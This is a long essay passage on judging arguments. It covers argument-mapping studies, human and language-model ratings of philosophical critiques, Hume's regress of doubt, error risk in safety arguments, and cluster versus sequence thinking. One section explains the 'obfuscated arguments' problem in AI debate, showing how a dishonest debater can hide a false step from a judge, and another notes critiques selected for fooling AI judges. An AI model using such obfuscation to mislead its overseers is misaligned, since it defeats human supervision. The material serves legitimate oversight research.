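Few readers will use a theorem prover, and many arguments are too imprecise for one. An argument map is a simpler way to show structure, using a diagram with each claim in its own box and lines from the premises to the conclusion they support. Premises that support a conclusion only in combination share a line, so a missing one is easier to spot. Drawing a map is a way to audit the premises without rewording them.

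The philosopher Tim van Gelder taught argument mapping at the University of Melbourne in the early 2000s. Over a one-semester course, his students' scores on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, more than students usually gain in a semester. But comparing scores before and after the course doesn't show how much of the gain came from the mapping.

Simon Cullen and colleagues ran a better-controlled study at Princeton, published in 2018. Students in a 12-week seminar worked in small groups to map arguments from philosophical texts. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test improved over the seminar by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group that didn't take it. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations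 higher than the comparison group's. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average seminar essay was better than about four out of five of the others.

These are large effects for a single course, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been more eager to improve. They also got hours of practice and feedback, which might have helped without any diagrams. The study is good evidence that people can learn to see the structure of an argument, but the admission test questions were short passages with known right answers. Nobody had to find an undiscovered flaw in a long argument, as LEO-II did.

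## Can careful readers or AI models agree on how good an argument is?

A theorem prover can certify that Gödel's conclusion follows from his axioms, but somebody still has to judge the reasons for the axioms. Cooper and colleagues assumed that people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion, and their dataset is partly a test of that assumption. It contains 442 texts that each defend a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, the mind or AI safety. It also contains 951 critiques of those texts, about half written by language models. Human raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

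### Centrality and strength

The centrality of a critique is the share of the position that would fail if the claims it attacks were false. Suppose an author gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each 50% likely to be true and each enough on its own to establish the conclusion. The conclusion is then 75% likely. Refuting one reason would lower this to 50%, a drop of a third, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 1/3.

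The strength of a critique is how far it succeeds in refuting the claims it attacks. If a critique only halves the probability of the claim it attacks, its strength is 0.5. In this example, multiplying that by the claim's centrality of 1/3 gives 1/6, and the probability of the conclusion also falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

A critique can score high on centrality but low on strength, as the ratings for an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs show. One critique is that the first premise, that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it a centrality of 1, because the argument would fail completely if that premise were a moral claim. But the premise only reports a belief, so they gave the critique strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1. Another critique is that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true,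 is a moral claim in disguise. All three raters gave it 1 for both centrality and strength.

A critique can also be strong without being central. For example, if someone argues that perfect memory makes AI systems potentially dangerous, a critic might describe a harmless system that remembers a great deal. This refutes the claim that memory always makes a system dangerous, but the original argument didn't make that claim.

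Raters often can't tell whether to lower a critique's score for centrality or for strength. One text in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting strategically. A critic objects that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally still has to guess whether a third, whom she hates, could win before she can decide how many to vote for. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product.

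### The agreement test

Four people independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a score only if they heard a good reason, not just because the others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater's scores were from the group's final average. Half of this distance comes from the overall score, and the other half comes from the product of centrality and strength and from scores for correctness, clarity, padding and keeping to a single issue. The distance was 0.08 to 0.13 for the raters' first scores and 0.06 to 0.07 for their last scores.

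These distances slightly overstate the agreement, because each rater's own scores are included in the average. With four raters, a person's final distance from the average is about a quarter smaller than her distance from the average of the other three.

Some of the improvement also came without discussion. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her scores before the meetings and before she saw anyone else's, which improved her figure from 0.12 to 0.08. She had language models' verdicts to check against, but rechecking seemed to help her much more than the models did.

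Most of the large early disagreements arose because people had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critic. Talking usually reduced these gaps to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. The whole project depends on people judging an argument separately from its conclusion, which students in the belief-bias experiments often failed to do. But Cooper and colleagues report this kind of agreement for only one critique.

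Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another concerned the argument that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by other people can. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The raters' scores for strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

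The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken that right into account.

The disagreement about freedom matters most for speculative arguments. Cooper and colleagues point out that people's intuitions about a case often match the conclusion they already accept, so a rater who scores an appeal to intuition is partly scoring the conclusion. Many of the best-known arguments about anthropic reasoning, such as the one about Eve's pregnancy, appeal to intuition, so raters would probably agree least about them.

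### What the agreement is worth

The test had only six raters, and four of them wrote the paper. The raters came from the same research community and used the same detailed rubric. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results, and say they could not remove all subjectivity.

The rubric creates some of the agreement. For example, it gives no strength to the objection that most philosophers reject a view. Someone who thinks expert opinion is evidence on a hard question would score that objection higher, and wouldn't obviously be wrong.

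Agreement among raters shows that they read an argument the same way, but even a large and varied group could agree on a mistake. If ten specialists had rated the argument for the anthropic shadow in 2010, they might all have found it strong and missed the error that Thomas later identified.

People who lack a shared rubric and hours of discussion agree much less. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair defending the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They made the same choice in 100 pairs, and chance alone would have produced about 90. Language models had written all the arguments, so many pairs may have been close in quality. The graduates also had to predict what would persuade someone else, not judge how good the arguments were. Still,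 two experts who read an argument and give their opinions should not be expected to agree as much as Cooper's group did.

### How close the models came

Cooper and colleagues also asked language models to rate the critiques, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. The fairest comparison uses critiques that both Cooper and a second person had rated, and measures how far that person's ratings and GPT-5's were from Cooper's first scores.

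| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were 1.3 to 1.5 times as far from Cooper's as her colleagues' ratings were. That is close enough to be useful, but the human raters were clearly closer to her.

A second measure uses only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the gap between the two critiques' human scores. GPT-5's average error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

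Some of the models' mistakes were elementary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument at 0.9, while the human raters had scored it between 0 and 0.05. Its explanation was that the argument's first premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought.

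Giving the models a budget for extended reasoning made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

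Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. This version makes up 60% of the index, which measures how well models reason about questions without checkable answers. The rest is a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a set of questions on decision theory. By August 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

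The highest combined score anyone could expect is about 91. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, a model's score on the critiques is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average human rating, multiplied by 100. Human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on the critiques. With perfect scores on the other two tests, the combined score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will approach the limit on the critiques around mid-2027.

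A model at that limit would predict the raters' judgments as well as the raters do. It would lose points if it noticed a flaw that all of them had missed. The dataset can therefore show that a model matches a small group of careful people, but not that it surpasses them.

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) found that the best of 12 older models agreed only moderately with crowdworkers about which of two arguments was better. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

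### Judging by style

A model could also score well by recognizing writing styles, without following any of the arguments. In the original dataset, critiques written by models are mostly weak, and long critiques written by the research team are almost always strong.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports both a sign of this problem and a partial remedy. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a Chinese model small enough for them to retrain. Among critiques that the human expert had scored at 0.1 or below, Qwen before retraining gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. It may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good reasoning. The team had also selected some of the model-written critiques for having fooled other AI judges, which may have contributed to the gap.

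After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen gave none of these critiques 0.9 or more and closed about half its gap with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging because a small team could collect that many ratings. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't simply memorized phrases. But a reworded critique can keep other superficial features, such as its length or the order of its points.

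In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave a score straight away and 0.050 when it first reasoned step by step, so some reasoning seems to help a strong model, at least a little. This is consistent with the earlier result from 2025, when even the models without extended reasoning had instructions to think step by step, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more of it.

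(The 0.050 also looks better than GPT-5's 0.080, but the two models rated different sets of critiques. Prompts matter too: *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cautions that its own scores on the dataset are not comparable with the published ones, because it had to use a different prompt.)

### Consistent but pliable

Even when nobody knows the right answer, we can check whether a judge contradicts itself. In the 2026 index's consistency test, one copy of a model estimates the probability of a claim, and another copy estimates the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. If the second estimate is higher, the model has committed the conjunction fallacy.

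Consistency tests are easy to run and need no expert, but passing them is weak evidence of good judgment. In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld asked 32 models to rate critiques and reworded versions of them. Models that gave more consistent ratings were also somewhat better judges, with a correlation of 0.38 excluding one extreme case and 0.19 including it. GPT-4.1 nano was among the most consistent models, yet its ranking error in the 2025 tests was 0.173, the same as random guessing.

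Training a model on its own judgments can make it more consistent but less reliable. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took moral dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight competing arguments about each. The model then judged the arguments against one another, and the researchers trained it to write more like the winners.

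Before this training, Gemma was already a reasonable judge of arguments. It compared 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated, and in about two-thirds of them it chose the same argument regardless of which came first. In those pairs, its choice matched people's preference 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when that preference was strong. If a good judge of arguments could teach itself to reason well, this training should have improved Gemma's moral judgment.

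| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Took the storyteller's side, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model wrote "must" and "should" more often and hedged less. It kept its verdict when the options were swapped, but it still tended to agree with whoever was speaking, and it was slightly worse at the one task with clear right answers. It also became less consistent at judging pairs of arguments, leaving 47% unresolved, up from 34%, mostly because its verdict changed with the order of the arguments.

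Gemma-4 4B is far smaller than the leading models, which may be harder to sway. A version of Gemma several times larger was a much steadier judge, but it agreed with people only slightly more often. Similarly, other models that acted as judges in the legal study consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, although neither law graduate ranked GPT-4o last. The models were apparently responding to features that the graduates didn't think important.

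### Mistakes that nobody can find

So far, the critics and raters were looking for flaws that the authors weren't trying to hide. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, has to deal with authors who try to hide flaws. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. When one of them gives a complicated argument, the other points to the step that is wrong, and the judge needs to check only that step.

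In December 2020 Beth Barnes, who had been testing debate with human debaters, described a way it can fail, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could give a long argument for a wrong answer, and nobody could find the faulty step, even an opponent who knew the answer was wrong.

An example from arithmetic shows how a dishonest debater can win even when his opponent knows that his argument contains an error. He claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. He divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a lower half and an upper half, and says that neither half contains a factor. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so she has to guess which one to challenge. He then divides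 the half she chose, and she has to guess again. If she guesses wrong once, she is attacking a true claim and will lose, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in 1,000.

An honest debater could tell the judge that an argument must have a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two situations apart.

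Checking each step separately doesn't help. If a reader knows that exactly one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false but has no idea which, they should give each step a probability of 0.999. Every step then passes, although the probability that they are all true is zero, as with Plantinga's die.

Cooper and colleagues think the problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included a score for clarity. A critic who hides behind vague language should score low, but an argument made of many clear steps won't, because a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity under the rubric.

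Researchers have since tried to change the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with modest computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Their proof covers questions that a step-by-step procedure of manageable length could settle, with human judgments at some steps, but nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether the universe had a designer.

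In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a version called prover-estimator debate. One debater splits a claim into parts, and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The first debater must then argue that one of the estimates is too high or too low. In the arithmetic example, the honest debater can say that each half has a 50% chance of containing the factor. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either, so he can't reliably show that this estimate is wrong.

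They proved that the honest side wins under these rules if the argument for the right answer is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. An argument supported by many independent pieces of evidence can meet this condition. A long chain of steps usually can't, even if every step is sound. If a judge's confidence in each of 1,000 independent steps falls from 1 to 0.999, the probability that they all hold falls from 1 to 0.37.

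## How far should you trust an argument in which you can find no flaw?

A reader who finds no flaw in an argument may have missed one. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that merchants have a similar worry about their accounts. The rules of addition are certain, but merchants seldom trust a long sum for that reason alone. They structure their accounts to give them more assurance than the bookkeeper's skill could.

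### Doubts about doubts

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. A mathematician trusts a new proof a little more each time he checks it, more again when his friends approve, and most when the learned world accepts it. Hume concluded that even a proof makes its conclusion only probable, and how probable depends on how often such reasoning has gone wrong before.

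Hume then took the idea much further. Suppose a bookkeeper is 95% sure of a total. She got the 95% by judging her own reliability, and that judgment could be mistaken, so Hume thought she must lower her confidence. The judgment behind the lower figure is also fallible, so she must lower it again, and so on forever. He wrote that, by the rules of logic, the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

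The philosopher David Stove called Hume's argument the worst "ever conceived by a man of genius", and Peijnenburg and Atkinson took the title of their paper, *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, from his remark. The standard reply to the argument is that a person's estimate of her own reliability is as likely to be too low as too high. If the bookkeeper thinks her true reliability is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, she should still be 95% sure of the total. Hume was also wrong that any finite quantity must shrink to nothing if it is decreased endlessly. If 0.9 is multiplied by 0.99, then by 0.999, and so on forever, the product never falls below 0.89.

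Peijnenburg and Atkinson found two ways to read Hume's argument, only one of which fits probability theory. An example shows how far apart two such readings can be. Suppose each judgment in the series has a 0.99 chance of being right if the judgment that checks it is right, and a 0.04 chance if the check is wrong. The chance that all the judgments are right shrinks toward zero as the series grows. But the first judgment can be right even if a later one is wrong. If the series is endless and every judgment in it has the same probability *p* of being right, then

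*p* = 0.99*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.8. Someone who expects *p* to vanish has left out the second term, as Plantinga did when he multiplied his six steps.

Once the argument is repaired, Peijnenburg and Atkinson say, something does shrink to nothing, but not what many readers thought Hume meant. In this example, the influence of distant doubts shrinks. In a series of 100 judgments, the last one affects the probability of the first by less than one percentage point. (Not everyone thinks Hume made a mistake. According to *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, he thought of reasoning as a chain of ideas in the mind, so critics who attach probabilities to propositions misread him.)

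Hume didn't expect anyone to stop believing. He said that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that after the first or second doubt the mind is straining too hard for further doubts to have much effect. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) separates the endless regress of doubts from his earlier point that people should allow for their own record of mistakes. That earlier point holds even if the regress fails.

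### A long deduction from one premise

Doubts about separate premises can add up, as Adams's rule showed. In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter considers arguments with only one premise. If such an argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as its premise, so deducing the conclusion seems to add no risk of error.

Suppose a woman has good reason to be sure of a premise, and correctly deduces a conclusion from it in 3,000 simple steps. She knows that she slips about once in 1,000 steps, so she had only a 5% chance of making no mistakes. Schechter thinks she would be irresponsible to believe the conclusion. Since no particular step is to blame, he infers that a single correct step can leave a person with slightly less justification for its conclusion than she had for its premise.

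Some philosophers would answer that the woman is justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that she is justified. Schechter replies with the case of a pilot who calculates which way to turn and then learns that the altitude has probably given him hypoxia, which causes errors in arithmetic that the sufferer doesn't notice. In fact he is fine and his calculation is correct, but he would be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking his answer. This is a convincing example of how doubt about one's reasoning can undermine belief in its result.

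*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* makes a better objection, that the loss comes from memory. Sue deduces B from A. Ten years later, seeming to remember B, she deduces C from it, and she continues this way for seventy years. By the end she has little reason to trust her conclusion, but she lost that reason between the deductions, as her memory of each result faded. The same can happen on a smaller scale when the steps are a second apart. So each deduction may pass on all the justification its premise has at that moment. The pilot's case doesn't refute this, because he has special evidence that something is wrong with him, and Schechter's opponents can make an exception for such evidence.

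The objection weakens Schechter's claim about single deductions, but even if it is right, Sue may not be justified in believing the last conclusion. A reader at the end of a very long argument is in much the same position as Sue, whichever account is right.

### The formula for a possible mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what the chance of a mistake does to estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, so, as with a conclusion whose premises may fail,

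P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so her probability of catastrophe should be about 1,000 times the report's figure.

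One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Allowing for the greater care of people who write risk assessments, Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about one in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

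An argument can contain mistakes in its arithmetic, its model or its underlying theory. A correct calculation can rest on a bad model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored reactions in one kind of lithium. A good model can also rest on a bad theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within.

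### The colliders

Some people feared that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth, such as a hypothetical form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, physicists put the risk from this matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the physicists' argument. If each step had even one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

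They also call the safety case for this collider demonstrably flawed, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety without allowing for an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. But if Thomas is right that survivors may count their survival as evidence, the original reasoning was better than the correction. Either way, some experts were wrong about an important argument, which supports the warning even if this example fails.

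For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano declined to publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues asked what a person would have to believe to find the risk acceptable. The Earth then had 6.5 billion people. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, then

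P(X) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, the total probability of disaster stays below 0.00000015 only if P(X | not A), the probability of disaster when the argument is flawed, is below 0.00000015 / 0.0001, or about 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

But it isn't clear why the figure should be anywhere near 0.15%. Most flawed arguments that something is safe are about things that are safe anyway. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were one in a million, the expected loss would be 0.65 of a life. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what number to use, so the formula shows only that nobody was justified in putting the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰, not that the collider was too dangerous. The collider's years of safe operation since then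 can't settle the matter, because a risk of one in ten million would almost certainly have had the same result.

Giddings and Mangano gave a better defense of the Large Hadron Collider than a tiny probability of disaster. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop in stars, and that if they somehow lost the charge, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. As with the fibers of Peirce's cable, the other arguments can still hold if one is mistaken.

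### Which way a possible mistake points

The possibility of a mistake doesn't always raise a small probability. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. Someone may have fixed the draw, which would make the usual calculation of his chances wrong. But there is no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chances stay the same. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

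A reader who thinks an argument may be mistaken should therefore move back toward what she would believe without it. This hardly matters if the argument changes her estimate only slightly, but it matters a great deal if the argument leads to near-certainty. In Bostrom's example, the Doomsday argument raises the probability of the smaller of two possible human populations from 50% to 99.9%. A reader who sees a 20% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and would return to 50% if it were, should assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 90%.

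The formula also limits how strong evidence can be. The McGrews' estimate that the evidence multiplies the odds of the resurrection by 10⁴⁴ depended on treating the witnesses as independent. Suppose that, if there was no resurrection, there is one chance in 1,000 that the disciples strongly influenced each other, and that such influence had one chance in 100 of producing their reports. The reports then had at least one chance in 100,000 of arising without a resurrection, so they can't multiply its odds by more than 100,000.

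Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. If a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a reported risk of one in a billion is accurate, and a 10% chance that the risk is really one in a million, that reader should still put the risk at 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶. This is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### What it means to be convinced

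As a young man, the blogger Scott Alexander read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood can't be a memory of both a shift in the Earth's orbit and a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he calls this the correct response for someone who finds false arguments as convincing as true ones.

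In Bayes's theorem, the fact that an argument convinced you counts as evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often arguments for true and for false claims convince you. Suppose you start with a credence of 1% in some strange claim, and 90% of arguments for true claims of this kind convince you. How far your credence should move then depends on how often arguments for false claims of this kind convince you too.

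| Share of arguments for false claims that convince you | Likelihood ratio | Your credence after being convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% |
| 45% | 2 | 2% |
| 9% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.9% | 100 | 50% |

Alexander was in the first row for ancient history. A historian of the period might be in the third or fourth, so the same book should affect them very differently. The ratio can fall below 1 if the cranks on a subject argue better than the scholars. A reader can't look up her own ratio, but she can test herself as Alexander did, by reading the best cases for several conclusions, at most one of which can be true. If five of them convince her, she has been convinced of at least four false conclusions.

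How much you learn from finding no flaw in an argument depends on how likely you were to notice one. Suppose half of the arguments in some field have a serious flaw. An expert who would notice such a flaw 80% of the time, and finds none, can lower the probability that the argument has one from 50% to 17%. An amateur who would notice it 10% of the time can lower it only to 47%. If an argument is obfuscated, so that nobody can locate its false step, the expert learns no more from finding no flaw than the amateur does.

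In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl argues that people can often know that an argument is misleading even after they have studied it, found every step compelling and failed to find a flaw. This is plainly true of trick proofs that 1 = 0. Fantl extends the claim to arguments on controversial subjects, including the fine-tuning argument for God's existence. He thinks an atheist who can't assess the calculations about physics and probability may still know that there is no God, partly because it feels obvious to her and that feeling may reflect a lifetime of experience.

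Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw is much easier to justify for a trick proof that 1 = 0 than for a speculative argument. Everyone has excellent independent grounds for denying that 1 = 0, and mathematicians can show where the proof goes wrong. God's existence feels obvious to many believers, who could dismiss an atheist's arguments in the same way. Fantl is right that an amateur who can't find a flaw has learned very little. The amateur therefore has good reason to keep her earlier credence, but that credence is no better founded than before.

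### What the stubborn miss

If everyone ignored strange arguments, nobody would discover that a common belief was wrong. Alexander is glad that some people lack his helplessness, because only they can find such mistakes and make others consider them. But he thinks they are also more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians. Which claims seem strange also depends on where a person grew up, and in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is a strange claim.

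He also chose a subject on which it is easy to defer to experts. Archaeologists broadly agree about the Bronze Age, and their methods let them correct one another. But distinguished people disagree about the Doomsday argument, and specialists and superforecasters give estimates about AI that differ severalfold. A reader who defers to experts on such questions still faces much the same choice as before.

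Being stubborn does more harm when the stakes are higher. Suppose a government receives 100 strange warnings and only one is true. Investigating each costs $1 million, and heeding the true one would save $1 billion. A government that ignores them all is right 99% of the time but gives up a net gain of $900 million. This assumes that investigating would identify the true warning. If it can't, the government has to act on all 100 or none, and acting on a false warning may be expensive.

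*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle in its title, that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. It compares people who worry about AI with the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. One objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people's estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny. This reply works even for the superforecasters' 1%, but not for arguments that depend on much smaller probabilities. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent refutation of Pascal's mugging or the Doomsday argument, and has never met anyone who lives by them.

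### One chain or many rough views

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2014 that he could tell someone "I see no problem with your reasoning" and still give that reasoning little weight. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* contrasts two ways to reach a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes her best guess at each part and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several rough perspectives, works out the best choice from each, and limits the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

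Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people to colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar. She halves the vaccine figure twice, once for weak evidence and once for doubts about the organization. She cuts the space figure by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% because experts prefer the other charity, and 95% because charities like the other one have a better record. Together, these cuts divide the space figure by 8,000. But the vaccine figure has also fallen to a quarter, so the space charity still has the higher figure if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. Anyone who counts trillions of future lives will easily get such an estimate.

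A cluster thinker treats the calculation for the space charity as one point in its favor, however large the number. She chooses the vaccine charity because it has a good and fairly reliable estimate, a stronger organization, expert support and a better record. She also gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

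Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking mainly because one bad number can make the result of a whole chain of estimates badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worthwhile and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If the right figure for one of them is 0.001%, the product is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky thinks omitted conditions and generous guesses usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. But a chain can also make a plan look worse than it is, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

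He adds that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let one dominate. If one model differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a programming error. This is the best argument for a cap, and it resembles the formula of Ord and colleagues. In both, the more extreme a result is, the more likely it is to come from a mistake. But forecasters learn which models to trust by seeing results, and nobody can do that for models of space colonization.

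The cap also depends on how a person counts. "Experts prefer it" and "it has a better record" are two points for the vaccine charity, but if the experts were going by the record, they should count as one. GiveWell also suggests including the perspective that conventional wisdom is correct, which will tend to defeat a strange conclusion even when it is true. Karnofsky acknowledges part of this problem. He recommends cluster thinking for decisions, but he thinks the world has too little sequence thinking and recommends it for discussion and discovery, because it makes assumptions explicit and lets people see how much a surprising factor could matter.

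### Is 1% a modest number?

Sequence thinkers can answer anyone who doubts a step by granting that it is probably false, giving it a probability of 1%, and pointing out that the stakes are still enormous. The most developed dispute about this reply concerns longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be one of our main priorities. Some longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will become very low, and stay low, if people survive the next few centuries. If they are right, the future could contain 10³⁰ people or more, compared with about 10¹⁰ alive today.

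The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that critics can't defeat longtermism by showing that this hypothesis is probably false. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of being worth 1 unit and a 1% chance of being worth a million. Its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, is about 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance.

Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit, and objects that the 1% needs an argument. Anyone can invent a claim with vast stakes, such as that everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up, listening to Christmas carols. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless detailed stories about the distant future exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. The time of perils combines three claims: that the risk this century is perhaps 10–20%, that it will fall by a factor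 of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low for a million years or longer. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

He adds that the probability shrinks quickly when the move is repeated. A longtermist might use it for the time of perils, for the size of the future population, and for the moral theory on which she should maximize expected value. At 1% each time, three uses leave one chance in a million, and twelve leave one in 10²⁴.

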